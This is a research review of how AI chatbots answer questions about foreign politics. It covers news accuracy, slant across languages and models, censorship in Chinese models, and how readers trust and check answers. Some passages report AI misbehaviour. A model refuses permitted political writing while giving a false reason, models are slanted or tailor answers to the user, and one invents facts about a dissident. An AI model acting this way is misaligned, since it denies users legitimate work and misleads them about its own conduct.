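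The national results are also weak evidence of how well chatbots explain each country, because most of the shared questions were about international news, such as American tariffs, the earthquake in Myanmar and the war in Yemen. When Finnish journalists rated an answer about Orbán, they were testing what a Finn would learn about Hungary, and no Hungarian broadcaster took part. The study is therefore a fair test of asking about foreign news from home. Its raters could check the facts but were often outsiders to the country in question. The 15-country study used specialists on each country or topic, but collected far fewer ratings.

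The clearest difference between languages was that assistants were significantly more likely to include direct links in English than in other languages. Georgia's public broadcaster noted that, in most answers, assistants fell back on English-language summaries even when asked in Georgian for the broadcaster's own site. For Hungary, assistants cited more local reporting when asked in the national language, but the Georgian case suggests that this does not always happen.

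The report gives one example of answers that seemed to change with the audience. When asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada listed Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to a Belgian broadcaster listed the EU. Because the assistant, the language and the requested source also differed, the example cannot show which difference changed the answer.

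### Change over time

Only the BBC has results from two rounds. In its results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The real improvement could be larger, because the first round used paid versions of some products and the second used only free ones. It could also be smaller, because the broadcasters had to finalize the second set of questions further in advance, which left fewer of the fast-moving stories that assistants handle worst.

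The EBU does not seem to have repeated the international study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event on AI in July 2026. One likely reason for not repeating the study is the time it takes, since journalists said that checking a single answer could take hours.

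The closest study from 2026 is Forum AI's, which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The EBU's figure was 45%, but the difference doesn't show that chatbots have become worse, because Forum AI used different questions and a combined failure rate rises when more criteria are added or each is applied more strictly. Forum AI's 36% for factual errors also isn't comparable with the broadcasters' 20%, because the broadcasters counted only serious errors.

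## Comparisons of political slant between languages and between models

Researchers ask chatbots the same question in different languages, or ask it of different companies' models, and compare the answers. This can reveal differences that someone would miss when judging whether a single answer seems fair. Most of these studies measure slant, which is how far an answer favours one government, leader or side of a dispute.

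### Scores for world leaders

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) turned questions that pollsters ask about politicians into a measure named FavScore. It has 39 questions, such as whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy and whether the leader can get things done. The model answers on a four-point scale with no middle option. The researchers convert each answer $x$ to a score between −1 and +1, then average the 39 scores:

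$$s=\frac{x-2.5}{1.5}$$

A 3 becomes 0.33 and a 2 becomes −0.33. If a model gives a leader a 3 on 26 questions and a 2 on the other 13, the FavScore is (26 × 0.33 − 13 × 0.33) / 39, or 0.11.

Eight models rated the people who led 197 states in April 2025, in both English and Mandarin. The researchers classified each leader as democratic or authoritarian using ratings of political systems from V-Dem, a research institute.

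| Model | English, authoritarian leaders | English, democratic leaders | Mandarin, authoritarian leaders | Mandarin, democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta* | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
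| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

*These models refused many of the questions, so their scores are less reliable.

Every model rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. But six of the eight also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin, so part of the increase was not specific to authoritarian leaders. The gap between the two groups' ratings was smaller in Mandarin for six models, most of all for Ministral and DeepSeek, and slightly larger for Gemini and Grok. In both languages, all eight models rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones on average.

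The differences are small. The typical gap in English is about 0.15, less than a quarter of one step on the four-point scale (0.67). These are averages over many leaders and could hide larger differences for particular ones. Some questions also measure something other than approval, since a person who detests a dictator might well agree that he gets things done.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested whether models favour their own country's leader. In March 2025, the researchers asked models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

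All four models gave Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky positive ratings overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negative ones. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably, though it put him slightly below neutral on human rights and consistently rated Macron above him. When asked in English about six countries and territories and the United Nations, DeepSeek gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan. The model from Mistral, a French company, rated Macron no higher than the others did.

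DeepSeek therefore favoured Xi only in comparison with the other models, which rated him much lower. Its ratings of Xi and of China rose when the questions were in Chinese, especially in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek absorbed Western coverage from its training text, and that its developer's rules then limited what it could write about China. As evidence of such rules, they cite the reasoning DeepSeek wrote before rating Xi, which called the subject "a highly sensitive topic" and included a plan to avoid commenting on his domestic policies. The answer then declared resolute support for him.

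### Disputes between countries

Researchers at Qatar University tested whether models change sides in a dispute when the language changes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir, the Kuril Islands and China's rule in Tibet. They first put each question directly, in English, in three wordings. Then they tried four other methods:

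- adding a short argument against the model's first answer
- adding arguments for both sides
- reversing the question, for example from "justified" to "unjustified"
- translating it into the main language or languages of the countries involved

Models tended to side with the country whose language the researchers used. In disputes between countries with different languages, a model's answers in the two languages took opposite sides in 36.7% of cases. This is probably 18 of 49 cases, since there were seven such disputes and only seven models could answer the translated questions. For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. In English, all nine models sided with Greece.

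Across the seven models, translating the questions changed 30 positions, not many more than the 27 changed by a brief opposing argument. Arguments for both sides changed 25, and reversing the question changed 15. The translation count is hard to compare with the others. Counting a change in either country's language raised it, but translating only the questions tied to particular countries lowered it.

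On two issues, no method changed any model's answer. All nine models answered that four Arab states were wrong to blockade Qatar in 2017 and that Palestinians are oppressed. Everyone in the Qatar dispute speaks Arabic, so translation could not contrast one country's texts with another's. Translation could have provided that contrast on the Palestinian question, but the answers were the same in both languages. The answers may be stable because the evidence is strong or because most of the training text favors one side, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

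DeepSeek's answers favored the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, while the other models' answers mostly favored the opposite side. On four of the five, no method changed DeepSeek's position.

The political slant of newer models also varies by language, but on the war in Ukraine it varies in strength rather than direction. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. His score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so −100 is the most pro-Ukrainian score possible.

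The score was negative in every language. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Someone who asks in Russian therefore gets a weaker form of the same lean, not the Kremlin's view. Similarly, in the Qatar University results, none of the seven models tested in Russian and Ukrainian switched its overall position on who was justified in the war.

Chupilkin also matched languages to countries and found that less pro-Ukrainian scores went with more favourable public views of Russia and less aid to Ukraine. He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but he did not trace any. Part of the pattern may instead arise because a model that handles a language poorly might give similar ratings to every statement, which would pull its score towards zero. The score closest to zero was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic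 with little text online. Poor language ability is much less likely to explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian.

Language seems to matter less when speakers of different languages share a political system. German- and French-speaking Swiss vote on the same proposals, whereas Greek and Turkish speakers read opposing accounts of the Aegean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss referendums to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, Claude on 93.8% and Mistral on only 50%. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) also found few differences between five Western European languages, but says that Chinese or Arabic might give different results.

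### Refusals and official phrases

A model can also slant a reader's picture of a country by declining to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media.

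In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Models refused less often in English, but the language made much less difference than the developer's country.

Some answers were worse than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu point out that such failures do the most harm to people who know the least. Someone who has just come across Liu's name could believe the answer.

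Chinese regulations are a likely cause of the refusals. Since August 2023 they have required AI companies to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public. Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the rules took effect, which could explain its lower refusal rate, but so could its academic origins. The study compares existing models, so it cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu drew up the questions in June of that year.

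Official Chinese positions can also appear in answers about other countries. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four newer Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. When asked in English how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. When the models were asked about the treatment of political opposition, Chinese official content replaced much of the answer in 23% of cases in English and 65% in Mandarin. This did not happen with questions about food and geography, except those about Taiwan.

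In this test, language strongly affected the results for three of the four models. On the ten topics CEIAS compared across languages, GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14%. CEIAS asked each question once, used a Claude model to score the answers, and ran the models through OpenRouter, which may send requests to providers that add their own instructions. The rates may therefore differ in the companies' own apps.

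American models also refuse some political requests. The Oversight Board asked ten models, in English, to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that enforce laws against such criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five places that don't. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%, respectively, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none for either group. Asking for a flyer is different from asking for information, though. When the board asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups.

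### Left and right outside the United States

Many slant tests place models on a left-right scale, which works fairly well for some European parliaments. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that in three countries, including the Netherlands and Norway, models agreed most with green, left-wing and social democratic parties and least with conservative and far-right ones.

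*Polar* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from real political statements in the United States and South Korea. Each item gives a neutral opening and two opposing endings, and the score depends on which ending the model assigns the higher probability. All 38 models leaned left on economics and progressive on social issues when tested on American content, but they clustered near the centre on South Korean content.

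The central economic position came partly from averaging. Models leaned right on South Korean market questions, such as corporate tax and property regulation, and left on labour questions, such as the minimum wage and insecure jobs. Suppose a model chooses the right-wing ending on 60 of 100 market items and the left-wing ending on 60 of 100 labour items. It has chosen 100 endings from each side, so its economic score is exactly central even though it has a slant on both topics.

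Other South Korean questions have no close American equivalent, such as how to deal with North Korea, whether to keep the National Security Act and how much power prosecutors should have. *Polar* puts policy towards the North on the same progressive–conservative scale as gender equality. A model that favoured both gender quotas and a hard line on the North could therefore appear moderate, and a reader who saw only its average could not tell its position on either issue.

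Translating the South Korean items into English also shifted models to the left, and translating the American items into Korean moved them towards the centre. An outside reader who asks about South Korean politics in English may therefore get a more left-leaning account than a South Korean asking in Korean. But the test measures the probabilities that models assign to ready-made sentences, and it uses models whose internal probabilities are available, so it is only indirect evidence about what chatbots write.

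A left–right scale also misses disputes over how a government holds power, which is why Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat democracy and authoritarianism as a separate dimension. In Hungary, for example, observers usually place both Fidesz and Tisza right of centre, and much of the argument between them is about the state that Orbán built. An answer's left–right score would therefore be a poor guide to which party it favoured.

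### Objections to tests of slant

Most of these results come from questions that force a choice, such as rating Macron from 1 to 5. Few people ask chatbots such questions, and the format itself can produce a finding of bias. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the American or Indian party or leader they named, and asked which was more plausible. The study counted a model as biased if it answered consistently, so it is unsurprising that all six had bias rates above 90%.

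The models linked Democrats with positive statements 600 times and Republicans 48 times. India's governing party, the BJP, drew both the most positive and the most negative associations, perhaps just because the models were trained on more text about it.

Open-ended tests best answer this objection. For *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted requests from real users, such as for a letter, a report outline or the plot of a novel. They combined 100 of these with 60 issues, three framings and two languages, giving each of four models 36,000 prompts. They checked a language model's ratings against human labels for 500 texts, then used it to rate how positive each response was.

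The language effect persisted in the open-ended test. On issues about China, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts that were entirely positive rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. For Llama 3.3, an American model, it rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. Across all issues, the prompt language changed the mix of positive and negative texts slightly more than the model's country of origin did. Pan and Xu found the reverse for refusals. The two results are compatible, because a developer's rules may determine whether a model answers, while the language affects the tone of its answer. About half the texts on China were neutral, which a forced-choice test would not have shown.

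Translation is another weak point because it can change a question's meaning. Alali and colleagues used translation software, and in one Russian prompt they printed, the question of which side is justified in the war in Ukraine became roughly which side "came forward". By contrast, native speakers reviewed the FavScore translations, and Lim and Röttger translated their prompts by hand.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compares five models' answers to the Political Compass, a questionnaire with 62 statements, in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten pairs of models, the model that was further left (or more libertarian, on the social scale) in English was not the one in Spanish or French, though some of these models had almost equal scores to begin with. With independent translations, the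 models' positions still varied by language, but individual shifts changed in size and sometimes in direction. It is therefore safer to conclude that language affects the scores than to trust an exact figure for one model in one language.

A model may also adapt to the person it appears to be talking to. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* argues that this happens in Brazilian politics and describes personalised echo chambers. *We're Cooked!* (2026) reviews evidence that giving a model a persona can easily change its stance on territorial claims. A question in Turkish suggests that the user is Turkish, so some of the language effect may come from the model tailoring its answers to please the user. However, in an earlier test described by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the prompt language moved models about two and a half times as far as assigning them a nationality. That suggests language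 does more than signal nationality, although a nationality assigned to the model is different from one it infers about the user. Either cause is a problem for an outside reader using a translation tool, because someone in Manila who asks in Turkish may get an answer tailored to a Turk.

The hardest objection to answer is that many disputes have no agreed neutral point. A FavScore of zero for every leader would treat an elected prime minister and a dictator alike, which few people would consider fair. Equal agreement with Russian and Ukrainian claims about the invasion would not be neutral either if the evidence for one side is stronger. Comparing languages avoids part of the problem, because researchers can show that an answer changed without deciding what it should have been. But they cannot tell which version was better unless the answer includes facts they can check, such as who Liu Xiaobo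 was.

### What a single question hides

People who use a chatbot in one language do not see what it tells people who use other languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that this makes slant hard to correct, because users cannot object to differences they don't notice. Someone who asked about the Aegean islands in English would have received an answer that favoured Greece. A second chatbot would probably have given a similar answer, since all nine models in the Qatar University test favoured Greece. Only asking in Turkish might have shown how unsettled some of those answers were.

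Refusals can mislead in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it could not target any political figure in any country. A user who asked only about Turkey would have no reason to doubt this. The Oversight Board could tell that the claim was untrue because it had also requested flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles, and the model wrote them every time.

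Some slant is obvious even to a newcomer. When CEIAS asked Qwen about Taiwan's national cuisine, the answer began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A change in tone is much harder to spot, because a reader who sees one glowing text about a Chinese policy can't tell whether the model writes such texts 11% of the time or 30%.

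## How readers use and judge answers they cannot check

A slanted or mistaken answer does harm only if someone believes it. How often that happens depends on how many people ask chatbots about politics, whether they look at the sources, and whether they know enough to notice an error.

### Surveys of use and trust

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country in August and September, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary on a website of research notes. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an article by one of the report's three authors, reports that 38% of people used generative AI to get information in a typical week,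 up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. The comparison over time covers only the six countries that took part in all three years.

Only 9% used it for news, up from 6% a year earlier. That figure probably leaves out many questions about politics, because someone who asks how Brazil picks its judges may think of this as researching a topic (24%) or getting a factual answer (18%). The 38% includes people who asked only about non-political subjects, such as recipes. People also see AI answers without opening a chatbot, and 57% saw an AI summary on a search page during the week.

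Most people who use these tools trust them. Among those who used AI for news, 72% trusted the answers, compared with 75% for factual questions and 76% for advice. But people who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them. An earlier Reuters Institute survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of everyone. The 44% and 72% come from different questions asked in different sets of countries, so they don't show that trust rose between the surveys.

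More people use AI for speed and ease than for reliability. When Simon and his colleagues asked why people use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, 56% chose the ability to converse, and only 21% chose getting more reliable information than elsewhere.

None of these figures is specific to questions about foreign politics. The closest comes from the Reuters Institute's earlier survey, in which 33% of people who use chatbots for news gave translation into their preferred language as a reason. Some of them must be outside readers, but others may be migrants following the news where they now live. The surveys also don't reliably measure how often people consult a chatbot first about a political subject. In the same Reuters Institute survey, 24% of people who use chatbots for news said they go to them first "for most things", which could include much besides politics. Since 10% of respondents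 use chatbots for news, that is between 2% and 3% of everyone surveyed, and only 1% called AI their main source of news.

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hungary and Romania, where trust in the news is low, and in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is less free. The answers may not be a sound basis for judging a source, since chatbots often warn about outlets without giving evidence.

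### Whether the cited sources affect satisfaction

Search Arena, the collection of questions that Carragher and Carley used to study state media, also records which answers people preferred. Users of its website see two models' answers to the same question and say which is better. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed about 24,000 Search Arena conversations from March to May 2025. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets.

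Yang tested whether people preferred answers that cited better news outlets, or outlets with a particular political leaning. The test used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $q$ based on features such as its length and the share of its news citations that go to low-quality outlets. The probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A-q_B)}}$$

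If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%. The analysis estimates how much each feature adds to the score.

Users preferred longer answers. The quality of the cited outlets, their political leaning, and the share of citations that went to news had no significant effect on users' choices.

This is weaker evidence of indifference than the size of the collection suggests. Yang could use only conversations in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, which left 1,534 comparisons. Depending on the company, between 90% and 96% of the cited news sources were high-quality by the ratings Yang used. Few users therefore chose between an answer based on good reporting and one based on bad reporting, and the test could easily have missed a modest preference.

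Most of the questions were also about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment. The leaning scores are based on which outlets American Democrats and Republicans share on Twitter, so they are little help in placing a Hungarian newspaper between Fidesz and Tisza. Readers who care about an outlet's leaning can only take it into account if they recognise the outlet's name.

In an experiment by Li and Aral, which Yang describes, adding citations made people trust an answer more, whether or not the citations were valid or relevant. This is more worrying for outside readers, who may take a link as evidence when someone who knows the Hungarian press might notice that it leads to the wrong kind of site.

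How often a model cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about the news, with instructions to cite their sources. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its responses and was 85.0% accurate. Gemini 3 Pro gave one in only 84.7%, the lowest rate of the six, but was 93.7% accurate. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship between citing and accuracy, but these results show that a model that nearly always cites something can be wrong more often than one that cites less often.

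### How often people open the links

People report clicking through to sources much more often than researchers observe them doing so. In the Reuters Institute's earlier survey, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Much of that gap exists because only 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% is roughly two fifths of those users. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower share from a British survey, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. That survey was for an association of publishers, which has an interest in the subject.

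Records of what people do give even lower figures. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses browsing data from an American panel to study Google's AI Overviews. The next table compares its main result with three others. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots, in which ChatGPT had the highest rates of checking. Focus Digital, a marketing agency, estimated an average for six AI products. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) measured clicks on English Wikipedia before chatbots became popular.

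| Product | What the figure counts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Visits to a page with an Overview that led to a click on one of its sources | 1 |
| ChatGPT | Participants' clicks on references | About 12 |
| ChatGPT | Participants hovering over references | About 22 |
| Six AI products | Displayed citations that users clicked | 5.78 |
| Six AI products, informational questions | Displayed citations that users clicked | 3.63 |
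| English Wikipedia | Loads of pages with citations that led to a click on a reference | 0.29 |

These rates have different denominators, so they can't be ranked precisely. Participants in the ChatGPT study also knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

People report clicking the links in AI answers far more often than browsing data shows, and the gap is too large to explain by the survey counting people while the browsing data counts answers. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, about a third of people who saw AI answers in search said they consistently clicked the links. If that third clicked on half the answers they saw, and nobody else ever clicked, the overall rate would be about 17%, but in the American browsing data it was 1%. Although the survey also covered other countries and search engines, many people probably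 overestimate how often they check.

An estimate that people click about one in twenty AI citations is closest to Focus Digital's figure of 5.78%, or one in 17. The agency, which sells help with getting cited by AI, compiled referral and citation data from several companies, converted them to one definition, and adjusted each product's rate for industry and question type. The result seems to give Perplexity, whose users click 14.82% of citations, as much weight as ChatGPT, at 4.27%, although ChatGPT sends websites about eleven times as much traffic. For informational questions, the type an outside reader is most likely to ask, the agency's estimate is closer to one in 28. The one-in-twenty figure is plausible as a rough average, but it was not measured directly.

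AI companies seem to expect few clicks. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) describes a court brief that quotes an OpenAI engineer saying users "won't click" links. The brief also cites Microsoft data showing lower click rates in Bing Chat than in ordinary search. Lawyers choose quotations to support their side, but the American browsing data are consistent with the brief. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a page with an Overview (26%, compared with 16% for pages without one).

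Readers ignored references before chatbots existed. The Wikipedia rate is lower than any of the AI rates, and 93% of the cited addresses got no clicks during the month of the study. But a Wikipedia article stays up for others to read and correct, so a reader who checks nothing still benefits from the few who do. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so if that user doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

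In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them, according to PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage*. In 2026, the most common reason chatbot users gave for clicking was wanting more detail (51%), but they were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to click to verify the news.

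Checking may decline with experience. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which people's use of traditional search engines fell by 21.7% after they adopted a chatbot, though the fall began only around week 20. The researchers suggest that users spent those weeks learning which questions the chatbot handled well and then stopped checking its answers with a web search. Users may instead have checked little all along and moved more of their questions to the chatbot over time. If the researchers are right, this is a particular problem for people reading about a foreign country, because they might never learn that a chatbot was wrong about a coalition in Kenya, while they would soon find out if it was wrong about a local restaurant.

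### Learning from a chatbot

It would matter less that people click on few links if they still ended up with accurate beliefs. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports randomised trials that tested this with 2,858 people in total. Some participants researched political issues by talking to a chatbot and others by searching the web themselves. Both groups got better at believing true statements and rejecting false ones, by about the same amount. The result held across the issues, models and prompting strategies tested.

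Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot around the 2024 election to find information relevant to their vote. The trials therefore tested something people already do, and they are the best evidence that using a chatbot need not leave people worse informed than using a search engine.

However, this comparison is only relative. A chatbot and a web search that are equally good sources on British politics could both be much worse on Cambodian politics, or one could be worse than the other. Someone searching the web sees a list of sites, some of them in Khmer, and may realise how little they can read. A chatbot turns whatever it finds into fluent English, which may hide that gap, but it may also be able to use a Khmer page that the searcher would have skipped. The trials can't show which effect is larger.

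The result is also an average. A person who learns nine true things and one false one from a chatbot can still score higher on a knowledge test, but that benefit is little help if the false belief is the one they repeat or act on.

### Stated uncertainty and visible evidence

A chatbot can help readers by indicating which parts of an answer are doubtful. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple form of this by asking 404 people medical questions and giving some of them answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. They seem to have been more accurate because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording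 such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

A warning may prevent a mistake when an answer is wrong, but it may also lead a reader to reject a correct answer. Current evidence gives little reassurance that models can put warnings in the right places, since the models in Hung's test almost never indicated that they lacked a fact. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the reader tell a doubtful claim from a sound one.

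In newer work, researchers try to show readers the evidence for each claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot system for analysing data such as records of website visits. Users can hover over a claim in the chatbot's answer to see the steps and results behind it. In two online experiments, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had these citations than when they had no explanation. When the system also highlighted inconsistencies between a claim and its evidence, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate. The researchers are cautious about the practical importance of this result, and they did not test whether people made better decisions.

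Highlighting is promising for an outside reader because it does some of the checking for them. Citations raised trust among Li and Aral's participants even when they were bad, whereas highlighted citations lowered trust in claims that the evidence contradicted. But the system compares a claim with data it has already collected. For a claim about Hungarian politics, it would have to find the right article, read Hungarian and recognise if the article is out of date. If the claim repeats an error in the article, the two will still match.

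### Whether prior knowledge helps people catch errors

There is little direct evidence that people who know a subject catch more of a chatbot's errors, though it seems obvious that they would. In the user study of references, participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources. They were also satisfied with systems whose references were less accurate, such as Qwen. The researchers conclude that people judged answers mostly by how plausible they seemed. That test is useful for someone who knows the subject, but a newcomer would find an outdated answer saying that Fidesz still governs Hungary plausible.

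Yang describes a study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which 21 expert users compared AI search with traditional search engines. The participants commonly noticed that answers misrepresented sources, credited information to the wrong source or left claims without a citation, and they distrusted some of the forums and blogs that the systems cited. The study had no novices for comparison, so we can't tell how much the participants' expertise helped them spot these faults.

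Knowing about AI helps in a different way. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, people with higher AI literacy, measured by a true-or-false test, trusted AI slightly less after the researchers controlled for their greater awareness of AI. fg-zettelkasten's summary attributes this to their knowledge of AI's limitations. A reader who knows that chatbots have training cutoffs may look for a date on the answer, but still can't tell which minister has resigned since then.

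None of these studies tested the same flawed answer about a country on both people who live there and people who don't. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and would provide the number most needed to estimate the risk to outside readers.

### An illustrative calculation

Even a low error rate can leave a reader with a false belief, because an answer about a country usually contains many claims. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any of the experiments. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever happens with the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

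$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40$$

A reader who believes everything therefore has a 40% chance of picking up at least one false belief. Now suppose another reader catches 70% of errors. For this reader, each claim has a chance of 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, of being both wrong and believed:

$$1-(1-0.015)^{10}\approx 0.14$$

The risk falls to 14%. The next table shows the chance of at least one false belief under other assumptions.

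| Chance that each claim is wrong | Reader catches no errors | Catches 30% | Catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 65% | 52% | 26% |
| 15% | 80% | 67% | 37% |

An estimated error rate of 5% is not obviously too high. In a test of six models on news questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 6.3% wrong and GPT-5 got 15.0% wrong. But those rates are per question, not per claim, and the questions may have been harder or easier to get right than a typical claim in an answer about a country.

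The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. A chatbot that wrongly believes Fidesz is in power will probably also name the wrong prime minister and the wrong opposition. In the extreme case, the ten claims are either all true or all false, and the trusting reader has a 5% chance of acquiring ten false beliefs. The average number of false beliefs is 0.5 whether or not errors are linked, but linked errors make a fully correct answer more likely and leave more errors in the answers that have any. The reader's ability to catch errors may also be linked across claims, because someone who has never heard of the April election has no reason to question any of the ten.

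The calculation also assumes that careful readers never reject a true claim. Suppose the reader who catches 70% of errors also wrongly rejects 10% of true claims. On average, they avoid 0.35 false beliefs per answer but lose 0.95 true ones, nearly three for every false belief avoided. A journalist might accept that loss to avoid errors, but someone who just wants to follow a conversation about Brazil might not. For the same reason, advice to distrust everything a chatbot writes is of limited use to outside readers, who can follow it only by learning less.

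### From domestic topics to foreign ones

Most of this evidence comes from people asking about their own country or about subjects such as medicine and consumer technology. Some findings should apply to foreign politics better than others.

The findings on how often readers click sources probably apply to outside readers too, and their rates may be even lower. If a source is in Hungarian, checking it takes more effort and reveals less. But English answers about Hungary mostly cite English sources, so outside readers could read many of them. Curiosity could also raise the rates, since someone planning to move to a country might read every page they can find.

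The Search Arena result probably applies to unfamiliar countries too. If users who recognise Reuters and the BBC show no clear preference for better sources, people who have never heard of Telex or Magyar Nemzet are unlikely to show one. They would find it equally hard to notice that citations are concentrated among a few outlets.

The experiment on expressions of doubt may be relevant to foreign politics even though its subject was medicine. Most of its participants presumably knew little about medicine, just as an outside reader knows little about the country's politics. People may feel more strongly about politics than about a drug's side effects, but they probably feel less strongly about another country's politics than about their own. An outsider with no stake in Hungarian elections has less reason to resist a correction than a Fidesz voter does.

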